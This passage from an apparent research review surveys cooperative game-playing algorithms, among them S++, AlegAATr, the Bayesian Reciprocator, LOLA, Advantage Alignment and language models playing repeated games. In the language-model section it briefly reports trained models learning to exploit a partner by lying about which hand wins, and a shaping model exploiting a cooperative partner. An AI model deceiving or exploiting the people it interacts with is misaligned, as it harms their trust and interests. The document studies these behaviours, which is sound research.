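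All three kinds of talking robot reached more than twice the cooperation rate of the silent one. Strategy signals had a significant effect on cooperation overall (*p* = 0.009) and on taking turns at the best set, which is the bargaining solution (*p* = 0.003). Participants could see that their partner was a machine, so the benefit of talk did not depend on hiding this.

Of the 45 participants, 36 proposed or agreed to take turns at some point, though only 12 made it their first proposal. When the robot gave signals of either kind, 23 of the 28 pairs in which the person raised the idea eventually took turns. With the silent robot, only three of eight did. In two of the pairs that never took turns, the person proposed the idea and then refused to let the robot have the best set when its turn came. Crandall and colleagues had seen the same kind of broken promise in matrix games.

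One result seems to conflict with those of Oudah and colleagues. Personal touch without strategy signals also raised cooperation (*p* = 0.007), while a courteous tone without plans had done no better than silence in the computer games. A face may be more effective than text. But the robot with personal touch alone still took account of its partner's proposals, while the courteous program without plans ignored them. Friendly signals may encourage people to keep making proposals, which helps only if the algorithm can act on them. The result could also be due to chance, since each of the two conditions had only eleven or twelve people.

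The robot's proposals also show that a message can be honest without being cooperative. In 12 of the 22 games with strategy signals, the robot proposed that it should always get the best set, for a total of 32 such proposals. Only four of the 22 people ever made the equivalent demand. The algorithm starts with a high aspiration level, and its messages reveal this to the partner.

The players' earnings reflect these demands. With strategy signals, the robot earned $1.04 per round and its human partner $0.76, compared with $0.76 and $0.46 without them. In a separate part of the study, pairs of people who could talk freely earned $1.08 each per round. Some of them compared the value of different divisions before agreeing on one, which the robot's fixed phrases did not allow. With signals, the robot earned nearly as much as a person in a talking pair, but its partner earned only nine cents more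 per round than people in silent human pairs, who made $0.67.

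## AlegAATr: judging strategies by the assumptions behind them

S++ learns whether an expert suits its partner mainly by following it for a while and observing the payoffs. This uses up rounds, and a low payoff does not show what went wrong. *AlegAATr the Bandit* (Pedersen and Crandall, 2023) introduced an algorithm that also checks whether the assumptions behind each expert hold. For example, an expert that punishes defection works only if the partner is willing to cooperate and returns to cooperation after being punished. AlegAATr (pronounced "alligator") tests such assumptions throughout the game and uses the results to correct the payoff it expects from each expert.

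### A method from robotics

The underlying method, assumption-alignment tracking, comes from work on robots that predict their own failures. *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits* (Gautam, Whiting and colleagues, 2022) applies it to a simulated robot that has to drive to its charger. The robot plans a route and estimates how long the trip will take, assuming among other things that its camera image is clear and its wheels run straight. Small programs called checkers test these assumptions during the trip. If earlier trips with similar test results took twice as long as planned, the robot doubles its estimate.

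Checkers can reveal a change before it affects the robot's overall results. Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, let the robot drive normally for 60 seconds and then added noise to its camera image. Predictions based on the checkers worsened at once, while those based on the robot's progress stayed favorable for a long time because the first minute had gone well. An algorithm that judges experts by their average past payoff is also slow to react when its partner changes strategy.

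### The procedure

In a repeated game, the method has four steps:

1. The designers list the assumptions behind each expert and write at least one checker for each assumption.
2. AlegAATr computes each expert's promised payoff, which is what the expert should earn per round if its assumptions hold.
3. Each expert plays many simulated games against other programs. AlegAATr records the checkers' scores along with the ratio of the actual payoff to the promised one, and uses these records to learn a correction factor *η*.
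4. In every round of the real game, the checkers update their scores, normally between 0 (false) and 1 (true). AlegAATr then follows the expert with the highest predicted payoff:

predicted payoff = *η*(*x*) × promised payoff,

where *x* is the list of current scores.

Pedersen and Crandall built two versions for repeated games. The more detailed one has 19 checkers and six experts. The table shows the assumptions behind each expert and what it would promise in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 60, 20, 100 and 0, given the compromises that S++ would compute:

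| Expert | Promised payoff | Assumptions about the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Bully-Punish | 80 | Will accept the smaller share; returns to it after punishment |
| Coop-Punish | 60 | Is willing to cooperate; returns to cooperation after punishment |
| Coop | 60 | Wants to cooperate; does not exploit a cooperator |
| Bullied | 30 | Insists on the larger share; does no further harm if it gets it |
| Maximin | 20 | Tries to keep the other player's payoff as low as possible |
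| One-round equilibrium | 20 | Plays the best response for the current round only |

The correction can also raise a predicted payoff. The prediction for the maximin expert is only 20 because it assumes the worst case, but the expert earns 100 a round against someone who always cooperates, so *η* is then 5. Multiplication cannot correct a prediction of zero, so some games would need rescaled payoffs.

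### Estimating the correction factor

The simpler version of AlegAATr, which has six checkers, estimates *η* by the nearest-neighbour method. It compares the current scores with those from the simulated games, finds the 15 most similar cases, and bases its estimate on their ratios of actual to promised payoff. In the robot studies, the distance between two cases was the sum of the differences between their scores, and closer cases were given more weight.

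The 19-checker version uses every simulated case for an expert but gives distant ones very little weight. A case at distance *d* has weight 1/(1 + *d*⁵), which is 0.97 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.03 at a distance of 2. The distance depends mostly on that expert's own checkers. Other experts' checkers count a quarter as much, and each round of difference in timing adds 0.2.

### An example with two strategies

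Suppose the partner has always cooperated and AlegAATr is choosing between Coop-Punish and Bully-Punish. It switches to Bully-Punish and defects, and the partner retaliates by defecting in the next round. Two checkers in the 19-checker version test whether the partner will accept being bullied. One runs in every round and multiplies its score by 0.3 when the partner refuses. The other runs only while Bully-Punish is in use and multiplies its score by 0.7. The checker that tests whether the partner cooperates with Coop-Punish keeps the same score, because AlegAATr was not using that expert when the partner retaliated.

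The scores below follow from these rules, while the values of *η* are invented for illustration:

| | Coop-Punish | Bully-Punish |
|---|---|---|
| Promised payoff | 60 | 80 |
| Scores before retaliation | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| *η* before | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Predicted payoff before | 57 | **64** |
| Scores after retaliation | 1 | 0.3 and 0.7 |
| *η* after | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| Predicted payoff after | **55** | 31 |

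To see where a value like 0.39 could come from, take three neighbours instead of 15. In these simulated cases, Bully-Punish earned 0.30, 0.40 and 0.75 of its promised payoff, and the cases lie at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 from the current scores. Weighting each by one divided by its distance gives

*η* = (10 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.40 + 2.5 × 0.75)/17.5 ≈ 0.39.

A single retaliation is therefore enough to change the choice of strategy. If both players defected in the second round, Bully-Punish earned 100 and then 20, an average of 60. An algorithm that used only past payoffs would still rate it as highly as steady cooperation.

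### What AlegAATr does in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Pedersen and Crandall traced the 19-checker version's predictions in a 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. AlegAATr started with Coop-Punish, which had the highest predicted payoff. As the partner kept cooperating, the predicted payoff for Bully-Punish rose, and AlegAATr switched to that expert and defected in rounds 6 and 7. The partner retaliated in round 7. The predictions changed quickly, and AlegAATr returned to Coop-Punish for the rest of the game.

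If both players defected in round 7 and cooperated again from round 8, the attempt left AlegAATr's total unchanged, since 100 + 20 equals 60 + 60, but its partner received 20 over the two rounds instead of 120. Another copy of AlegAATr resumes cooperation after this, but a person might not. AlegAATr is less loyal than S++ because it tests whether it can exploit its partner.

When its partner always defected, AlegAATr's predictions for all its experts fell. It mostly defected too but occasionally cooperated, which gave the partner a chance to respond. In another game, the partner defected for ten rounds and then switched to Coop-Punish. AlegAATr's predictions for Coop and Coop-Punish rose immediately, and the two players cooperated in most of the remaining rounds.

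### Using predictions only to explore

The 19-checker version always follows the expert with the highest predicted payoff, so a wrong prediction directly affects its play. The six-checker version, whose predictions are less accurate, relies partly on past payoffs. With probability *λ*ⁿ, it values an expert at the average payoff earned with that expert, and otherwise at the predicted payoff. The exponent *n* is the number of rounds since AlegAATr last used that expert, and *λ* is between 0 and 1.

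With *λ* = 0.9, for instance, AlegAATr would have a 90% chance of judging an expert it had just used by that expert's past payoffs. After ten rounds without use, that chance would fall to 35%. For an expert it had never tried, AlegAATr would always use the prediction. The predictions therefore mainly determine which experts AlegAATr chooses among those it hasn't used recently.

Unlike S++, this version cooperates for the first two rounds to show that it is willing to. It can change experts only every second round, so that the partner has time to adapt.

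### Results against other programs

Pedersen and Crandall compared AlegAATr with S++, EEE and belief-based learning. EEE usually follows the expert with the best past payoffs and occasionally tries another. Belief-based learning estimates how likely the partner is to be using each expert and chooses the best reply.

The 19-checker version earned more than each rival across 20-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Block Game, which Pedersen and Crandall call the Block Dilemma. They then tested the six-checker version in 50-round games, adding a coordination game and Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. They ran 500 simulations for each pairing in each game. The table shows AlegAATr's average advantage in normalised payoffs:

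| Partners | Over belief-based learning | Over EEE | Over S++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts that AlegAATr had trained against | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Other programs that do not learn | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| A copy of the algorithm itself | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| The three rival algorithms | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Every difference except the 0.00 was statistically significant, though with this many simulations even small differences can be. The advantage over S++ was largest against partners that AlegAATr had met in training, and less than half as large against unfamiliar programs. AlegAATr started with experience from simulated play, while S++ and EEE had to learn about their partners during the game, so the comparison measures the benefit of this preparation as well as that of checking assumptions.

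### Results with people

Pedersen and Crandall tested the six-checker version with 33 people, who played only the Block Dilemma. Each person played eight 20-round games, two against each of the four algorithms, in random order and without knowing which algorithm they faced. Their pay depended on their results. To get a wider range of behaviour, the researchers suggested to ten participants that bullying might earn them more, suggested to ten others that cooperating might, and gave the remaining 13 no advice.

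AlegAATr earned significantly more than EEE (*p* < 0.01), but its payoffs did not differ significantly from those of S++ (*p* = 0.512) or belief-based learning (*p* = 0.986). Its average advantage over S++ was about a third of its advantage over EEE. With participants who had been advised to cooperate, belief-based learning earned slightly more than AlegAATr, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

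A larger study might find that AlegAATr has an advantage over S++. There is little reason to expect an advantage over belief-based learning, at least in this game, because the difference was so small. This study also compared only the algorithms' earnings, not how often they and their partners cooperated. AlegAATr's payoffs alone do not show whether people did better with it than with S#, which earned more than its human partners in the robot experiments.

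The training may also have prepared AlegAATr poorly for people. Its simulated partners used the experts' strategies, in some games switching between them at random from round to round, and none imitated human players. Cao and colleagues found that predictions can fail in conditions outside the training data. After severe damage to a wheel, their robot detected the broken assumptions but kept predicting success, because its training had included no damage that severe. A person who defects out of confusion or resentment could lead AlegAATr to make a similar error.

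### The cost of writing checkers

Writing the checkers can take more work than writing the strategies. In the robot navigation study, Cao and colleagues needed about 1,100 lines of code for the robot's behaviour and more than 2,700 for the self-assessment. The designers also have to think of the right assumptions. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) argues that a sophisticated program may rest on a huge number of assumptions, and that identifying and checking them all is generally difficult.

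Adding progress checkers, which measure whether an expert is earning as much as expected, partly solves this problem. They react more slowly, but they can detect a problem even if the designers missed the assumption behind it. The 19-checker version has a progress checker for each of its six experts. A complete list may not be necessary, since the six-checker version also did at least as well as its rivals in the simulations.

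Pedersen and Crandall, in *Automated Feature Engineering for Contextual Bandits via AATention Transfer Learning* (2025), tried to generate the scores automatically. They trained a small neural network, called AATention, to reproduce the scores of handwritten checkers. Its inputs are written descriptions of the expert and the game, plus numbers that represent the current state. Designers can use AATention in a new game without writing new checkers, although AlegAATr still needs simulated play there to learn its correction factors.

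The training data came from Chicken and from the Junior High Game, in which several players give, keep or steal tokens. The researchers then compared AlegAATr using the network's scores with AlegAATr using handwritten checkers. The cooperation score in this table measures how well it did with partners inclined to cooperate, where 1 equals the payoff from full cooperation:

| Game | Average payoff, handwritten / generated | Cooperation score, handwritten / generated |
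|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 56.9 / 55.6 | 0.69 / 0.84 |
| Coordination | 87.6 / 86.6 | 1.00 / 0.97 |
| Chicken | −14.4 / −31.5 | 1.00 / 0.55 |

The generated scores worked about as well as the handwritten ones except in Chicken, even though the network had trained on that game. With the payoffs used here, players cooperate in Chicken by taking turns going straight while the other swerves. Pedersen and Crandall suggest that this pattern is harder to recognise than a repeated move. This is a serious weakness for play with people because taking turns is also the cooperative solution in the Alternator Game and the Block Dilemma. The network's scores are also harder for designers to interpret than a handwritten checker's.

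These tests used only programs and currency-market data, so they provide no evidence about games with people.

Later work raised doubts about how much the checkers contribute. Pedersen and Crandall (2026), in *REGAETuning out of Rabbit Holes in Mixed-Motive, Contextual Bandit Problems*, trained neural networks to choose among experts in three games. They scored each network by the lower of its two results with cooperative and uncooperative partners. Networks averaged 0.284 with only raw information about the game, 0.285 with only the checkers' scores, and 0.341 with both.

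The training method made a much larger difference. Networks that mostly repeated whatever had worked best so far averaged 0.188 and often settled on one expert regardless of the partner. Those that first tried experts at random, then refined their choices, averaged 0.418. Pedersen and Crandall concluded that the benefit of checkers may not always justify the work of writing them. But they expect AlegAATr's nearest-neighbour method to depend on checkers more than a neural network does, because that method has no other way to extract useful features from raw data. The study's seven human participants played with each other and with simple programs, not with AlegAATr.

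## Agents that model a partner's motives or learning

S++, S# and AlegAATr choose among strategies computed before the game. The Bayesian Reciprocator infers what its partner wants and uses this to decide how much to value the partner's payoff. Opponent-shaping agents learn during training how their own moves change what a partner learns. The studies described below tested these last two designs only with other programs, not with people.

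### Valuing a partner who reciprocates

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, introduced the Bayesian Reciprocator. Theory of mind is the ability to explain other people's behaviour by what they want and believe. The agent has no list of strategies, only a formula for how much it values each outcome:

*U* = *R*₁ + *B* × *R*₂

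Here *R*₁ is the agent's own payoff, *R*₂ is its partner's, and *B* is the agent's current belief, between 0 and 1, that the partner uses the same formula. The weight the agent gives its partner's payoff rises with *B*, from none at 0 to the same as its own at 1. If the agent can give up 1 so that its partner gains 3, doing so is worth −1 + 3*B* to the agent, so it gives when *B* is above one third.

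In the basic version, the partner can be one of three types: another reciprocator, a selfish player who values only their own payoff, or an altruist who always values both payoffs equally. The agent starts by assigning a 50% probability to the reciprocator and splits the rest equally between the other two. After each move, it applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each type's probability by the chance that this type would have made that move, then rescaling the probabilities so they add up to 1.

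A reciprocator's move depends on its beliefs about its partner, which depend on the partner's beliefs about it, and so on without end. To avoid this regress, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use the beliefs an outsider would form after seeing the same moves as both players.

### A belief update over three moves

Suppose that Alice and Bob take turns deciding whether to pay 1 to give the other 3 or to keep their money. Each makes the opposite move by mistake 10% of the time. Alice gives, Bob keeps by mistake, Alice keeps, Bob gives, and Alice gives again. Bob's beliefs about Alice change as follows:

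| Alice's move | Bob's move just before | Reciprocator | Altruist | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | None | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Gives | None | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| Keeps | Kept | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Gives | Gave | 94% | 5% | 1% |

When Bob keeps, the shared belief that he is a reciprocator falls from 50% to 17%. A reciprocator in Alice's place would then keep too, because −1 + 3 × 0.17 is negative. A selfish player would also keep, but an altruist would give. The three products are therefore 0.643 × 0.9 = 0.579 for a reciprocator, 0.321 × 0.1 = 0.032 for an altruist and 0.036 × 0.9 = 0.032 for a selfish player. Dividing each by their sum gives the 90%, 5% and 5% in the table.

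Alice's refusal makes Bob more confident that she is a reciprocator because he gave her a reason to refuse. If he had given first, the same refusal would have lowered his belief from 64% to 50%. A refusal on her first turn would have lowered it to 17%, and Bob would have stopped giving.

The same calculation shows that a person who forgives an apparent mistake could lose the agent's cooperation. If Alice had overlooked Bob's mistake and given anyway, he would have put 81% on her being an altruist and only 18% on her being a reciprocator. Since 18% is below one third, he would then have stopped giving to her. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the agent a "parochial cooperator" because it values only partners it recognises as its own type.

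### One rule for games that never recur

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the agent in the Game Generator, a program that creates a new decision every round. It varies the number of options, their costs and benefits, and whether there are two or three players. Because the options change each round and have no labels such as "cooperate", tit for tat has no previous move to copy.

The Bayesian Reciprocator can use the same formula in every round because the formula needs only the payoffs. With *B* at 0.3, for example, the agent would refuse to sacrifice 1 so that its partner gains 3 (a value of −0.1), but would sacrifice 2 so that its partner gains 7 (a value of 0.1). Its beliefs also carry over between decisions because they concern the partner's preferences rather than a particular move.

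However, a general formula does not guarantee that the agent will start by cooperating. If the agent is sure that its partner will cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 60, 20, 100 and 0, cooperating is worth 60 + 60*B* and defecting is worth 100. The agent therefore cooperates only if *B* exceeds two thirds, but *B* starts at one half, so the agent would defect at first.

The formula also adds payoffs without regard to how evenly the players share them. In the Alternator Game, an agent with complete trust values 100 for itself and 40 for its partner as much as the reverse, so nothing in the formula leads the players to take turns. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest adding fairness in later versions.

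### The evolutionary competition

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated populations in which players copied successful types more often than unsuccessful ones. In the Game Generator, each of the ten players was a reciprocator, an altruist or a selfish player. When players made mistakes in 2.5% of moves, reciprocators became the most common type once each pair played at least three rounds together. In nine-round games, reciprocators outcompeted selfish players as long as the error rate was below 30%. They also did better than a type that tries to keep both players' total payoffs equal.

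The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma allowed a comparison with seven fixed rules: constant cooperation, constant defection, tit for tat, generous tit for tat, win-stay lose-shift, Forgiver and an extortion strategy. Forgiver defects once after its partner exploits it, then returns to cooperation. An extortion strategy rewards its partner's cooperation just enough to make it worthwhile, but takes more of the gains for itself.

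When the Bayesian Reciprocator was left out, the most successful cooperative rule was win-stay lose-shift if players moved at the same time and Forgiver if they took turns. Constant defection replaced both in short games, at low benefit-to-cost ratios, and when errors were frequent. The cooperative fixed rules failed completely at error rates above 10%, while the Bayesian Reciprocator still outcompeted its rivals at two to three times that rate. It used the same settings whether players moved at the same time or took turns.

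The agent tolerates errors well because it judges each move against the whole history. In the example above, a refusal after two gifts would leave Bob's belief at 64%, high enough for him to keep giving. But the agent copes less well when players see different things, because it assumes that everyone saw the same events. A person who misread or forgot a move would violate that assumption. In one-off games where players learned about each other by watching, selfish players took over once 7.5% of observations were wrong.

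Two features of the competition favoured the Bayesian Reciprocator. Its list of possible types included its rivals in the tournament, so it did not have to handle unfamiliar strategies. It could also succeed by cooperating with copies of itself. A human partner is not a copy of the agent and may not fit any type on its list.

### Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness

Opponent shaping began with LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Most learning programs adjust their parameters, the numbers that determine their strategy, in whatever direction raises their own payoff. Foerster and colleagues call a program a naive learner if it does this while treating its partner as fixed. A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is a naive learner and estimates its own payoff after the partner's next adjustment.

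With one parameter per player, *θ*₁ for the agent and *θ*₂ for the partner, LOLA follows the slope

∂*V*₁/∂*θ*₁ + *η* × (∂*V*₁/∂*θ*₂) × (∂²*V*₂/∂*θ*₁∂*θ*₂).

*V*₁ and *V*₂ are the players' expected payoffs, and *η* is the size of the partner's learning steps. A naive learner uses only the first term. The second term multiplies how much the agent gains when the partner's parameter rises by how much the agent's own parameter changes the partner's incentive to raise that parameter.

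For example, suppose an agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 60, 20, 100 and 0. It always defects after its partner defects, and cooperates with probability *r*, currently 0.5, after its partner cooperates. The partner cooperates half the time whatever the agent does. Raising *r* to 0.6 would lower the agent's average payoff by 1.5 points a round, so a naive learner would lower *r*.

But the partner is learning, and raising *r* makes cooperation more profitable for it. With *η* at 0.01, the partner's next adjustment would raise its cooperation rate by 0.16 instead of 0.10. The extra 0.06 is worth about 3.6 points to the agent, more than the 1.5 points it gives up. LOLA therefore raises *r*, which makes the agent more reciprocal even though it optimizes only its own payoff.

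Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of agents 50 times in a Prisoner's Dilemma that gave each agent −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. LOLA agents averaged −1.06 a round and learned tit for tat in 81% of cases when they used exact gradients. When they had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, they averaged −1.17 and learned tit for tat in 66% of cases. Naive learners averaged −1.98 with either method.

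LOLA agents also played the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a grid collecting coins. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin was their colour. Players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone, which takes a sequence of moves. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour, while naive learners collected coins regardless of colour.

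These agents had access to their partner's parameters, which is impossible with a person. In another version, the agents estimated the parameters from the partner's moves, and the share of coins in their own colour fell to about 60%.

LOLA also assumes that its partner is a naive learner, which is false when both players use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) proposes a more consistent version and describes LOLA agents as "arrogant" because they expect to shape their partner without having to adapt to being shaped themselves. Another revision, *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), makes the method less dependent on how the parameters represent a strategy.

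### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a way to shape a partner without simulating its next adjustment. They start from the policy gradient, a standard training method that makes moves more likely if they turn out better than expected. The difference between the payoff expected after a move and the payoff expected before it is called the advantage. Duque and colleagues replace the agent's advantage *A*₁ in round *t* with

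*A*₁(*t*) + *βγ* × [sum over earlier rounds *k* of *γ*ᵗ⁻ᵏ*A*₁(*k*)] × *A*₂(*t*).

*A*₂ is the partner's advantage, *β* sets the strength of the added term, and *γ* gives recent rounds more weight. The sum in brackets is positive if the game has recently gone well for the agent and negative if it has gone badly.

The following example uses invented advantages, with *β* = 1, *γ* = 0.9 and one earlier round:

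| Agent's advantage last round | Move now | Own advantage | Partner's advantage | Modified advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | Cooperate | −0.5 | +2 | +1.12 |
| +1 | Defect | +0.5 | −2 | −1.12 |
| −1 | Cooperate | −0.5 | +2 | −2.12 |
| −1 | Defect | +0.5 | −2 | +2.12 |

If the agent learned from its own advantage alone, it would learn to defect after both good and bad rounds. With the added term, it learns to reciprocate, cooperating after a good round and defecting after a bad one.

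Duque and colleagues derive the term by assuming that the partner learns to maximise its own payoff and chooses a move more often when it expects a higher payoff from it. The agent can then influence the partner by changing the payoff that follows each of the partner's moves. If a move by the partner helped the agent, the agent benefits from making that move more rewarding for the partner, so training reinforces the agent's later moves that are good for the partner. If the move hurt the agent, training reinforces later moves that are bad for the partner.

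The added term is provably zero at any Nash equilibrium, so it does not push agents away from a good one. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the term cannot help agents that have already reached it.

In 16-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, agents trained this way learned a strategy that, averaged over ten training runs, was close to tit for tat. In a Coin Game where a player lost 3 points each time the other player took its coin, the agents cooperated with each other and with a program that always cooperates, and a program that always defects could not exploit them. They performed about as well as agents trained with LOQA, an earlier shaping method that Duque and colleagues built on.

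### Shaping with language models

The computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, so LOLA is impractical for language models. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) therefore used Advantage Alignment to train Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters. When they instead trained models from several families to maximise only their own payoffs, all the models ended up playing greedily.

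In one of their games, Trust-and-Split, each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10, and the other player values each at 1. The players exchange one free-form message each, then both propose how many coins to take. Over many rounds, they earn most by telling the truth about their hands and giving all the coins to whoever values them more.

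Agents trained with Advantage Alignment averaged 41.6 points each per round when paired with each other, compared with 27.5 for pairs of greedy agents and a maximum of 50. Against greedy partners, they earned 26.2 to the partner's 30.0, so they were only slightly exploited. With partners trained to maximise the players' combined payoff, they earned 44.9 to the partner's 37.1, so they took some advantage of generous partners, as the Bayesian Reciprocator did.

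Piche and colleagues also trained new learners against a fixed partner to see whether they would learn to exploit it. The learners ended up cooperating with the Advantage Alignment agent. When the partner was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to a low level of reasoning, they learned to take more than their share, sometimes by lying about which hand wins.

The training was unreliable. Two of eight runs with Qwen settled on greedy play, and all three runs with another model, Olmo3 7B, broke down and produced malformed text.

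Shaping does not always lead to cooperation. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained a small language model, Gemma-2-2b, as a shaper. Its partner was a copy that updated its strategy after every 20-round game, while the shaper updated only after five such games. The shaper could thus learn how its moves affected the partner's later behaviour. The table gives the average payoffs per round, with two naive learners for comparison:

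| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the Stag Hunt, both players do best when both cooperate, so the shaper led its partner to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it cooperated at first and then gradually stopped, while the partner kept cooperating and got almost nothing in return. The shaper produced mutual cooperation there only when Garcia Segura and colleagues changed its payoffs so that this outcome was best for it.

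A more recent approach makes no assumptions about how the partner learns. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained sequence models, the type of neural network behind language models, to play 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas. The agents played half of their games against another learning agent and half against randomly generated memory-one rules. They did not know which kind of partner they had, so they had to work it out from its moves and adapt during the game.

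Weis and colleagues traced how this led to cooperation. An agent that adapts to its partner within a game can be extorted, and a second agent trained against it learned to extort it. When two extorting agents then trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, until both mostly cooperated. Agents that trained only with another learner, or that were told whom they faced, ended up defecting.

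### What the agents need to know

The designs differ most in the information they need and when they need it:

| Design | Information about the partner | Training reported |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Reciprocator | Payoffs and a list of possible types | None for a new game; it updates beliefs during play |
| LOLA | Payoffs, learning step, and parameters or an estimate of them | Batches of 4,000 games for each update when estimating slopes |
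| Advantage Alignment | The partner's advantages during training; only the agent's own observations in play | 30 to 50 minutes on one graphics processor for the Coin Game and Prisoner's Dilemma; 6 to 48 hours for Qwen |
| Garcia Segura and colleagues' shaper | Payoffs and past moves | 200 to 300 training epochs |
| Weis and colleagues' agents | Past moves and the agent's own payoffs | Repeated training against a mixed group of partners |

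The Bayesian Reciprocator is the only one of these agents that could start a new game with a stranger without further training. If the person fits none of its types, it will still assign them to the closest type, and may punish or exploit them as a result.

For the trained agents, a wrong assumption about a partner's learning matters mainly during training. Once an Advantage Alignment agent's strategy is fixed, its partner does not need to be learning. Against a program that always defects, Piche and colleagues' agent lost only the first round of the Prisoner's Dilemma and then defected as well. But a strategy trained in one game is not ready for use in another, so these agents are less general than S++, which computes its options from any game's payoffs.

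LOLA and the shaper from Garcia Segura and colleagues depend more on the partner learning as expected, because they are designed to change the partner's strategy over many updates. People can change their approach after a single round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper's partner could have earned at least 1 a round by always defecting, but it earned only 0.10. A person would probably notice this and stop cooperating.

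### What a test with people would have to show

A convincing experiment would pair these agents with people they had not trained with, in games of a few dozen rounds. It would compare the agents with human partners, S# and simple reciprocal rules, and report both the agents' and the people's payoffs.

The Prisoner's Dilemma would be a poor choice for testing Advantage Alignment, since the agent plays it much like tit for tat. The Coin Game would be more informative because it has no single move to copy. To show that the agent shapes people's learning, researchers would also have to find that people cooperate more in later games because of how the agent treated them earlier.

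The most useful experiment would compare the Bayesian Reciprocator with a version whose belief *B* stays fixed. If the full agent cooperated more with people, the difference would be due to its inference. The experiment should also include mistakes that people can forgive, because the agent's formula makes it treat a forgiving partner as an altruist and give that partner less in return.

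## How language models play repeated games

A language model can start a new game with a stranger without further training, because it needs only a written description of the game. Unlike S++ and the Bayesian Reciprocator, it has no precomputed strategies and no list of partner types. Most studies of language models in repeated games pair them with other programs, but one of the best-known also paired them with people.

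### From a prompt to a move

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) used a procedure that later studies have largely followed. In each round, a program sends the model a text, called a prompt, containing the rules and payoffs in words, both players' earlier moves and scores, and a question about which option the model chooses. The options have neutral names such as F and J. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the program takes the more probable of the two options as the model's move.

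The model's parameters stay the same throughout the game. A Q-learner changes its table after each round and S++ changes its aspiration level, but a language model adapts only because its prompt changes. If the program left out the history, the model would play the tenth round as if it were the first.

With randomness switched off, as in this study, the model in effect follows a fixed rule that bases each move on the history of the game. In a ten-round game with two actions, the partner's moves can produce only 512 different histories by the last round, and only 1,023 different prompts over the whole game. Researchers can therefore work out the model's replies in advance.

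A model's play also depends on how many past rounds it is shown. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed its models only the last three. By round 6, a defection in round 2 is no longer in the prompt, so it can't affect the model's choice unless it set off retaliation that is still going on.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. They can use this text to compare payoffs or plan a punishment, but they don't have to work out the possible compromises, whereas S++ always does.

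### What training contributes

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, which includes stories about promises and revenge as well as textbook discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They then tune it to give answers that people approve of. Both stages could affect how it cooperates, though the evidence is indirect.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 models before and after tuning. They measured how well the probabilities each model assigned to the options matched people's choices. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes, the untuned model predicted people's choices better than its tuned version in 81 of 94 usable pairs. In games played only once, the tuned model predicted better by about four to one, and its predictions were closer to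 the Nash equilibrium.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning moves a model towards how people should act and away from the retaliation and reciprocity that develop over many rounds. But they measured how models predict people's play, and a model may not play the way it expects people to. If tuning does shift play in the same direction, it would not always make models more cooperative, because the equilibrium of a single Prisoner's Dilemma is to defect.

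In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) found that models' cooperation was more closely associated with which company developed them than with their size, generation or reasoning ability. He suggests that the companies' different tuning methods are responsible. But the companies also differ in other ways, so he cannot identify the cause from his data.

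### GPT-4 and the 144 types of game

Akata and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B and two older OpenAI models, all since replaced. The models played each other and themselves in all 144 types of 2×2 game for ten rounds each, giving 1,224 games. A model's score was its total payoff divided by the most it could have earned if both players had always chosen the moves that were best for it.

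GPT-4 had the highest overall score, 0.854. It scored 0.992 in games where the same outcome is best for both players, 0.871 in the Prisoner's Dilemma family, and 0.763 in games where both do better by settling on their second-best outcome. These scores measure earnings rather than cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Akata and colleagues studied more closely, each player earned 8 if both cooperated and 5 if both defected, while a lone defector earned 10 and the partner got nothing. Two players who always cooperated would each score 0.8, while a player who always exploited a cooperator would score 1.

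The models were told that this game would last ten rounds, so the equilibrium was to defect in every round. GPT-4 nevertheless started by cooperating. Against a scripted partner that defected only in the first round, it defected in every round after that.

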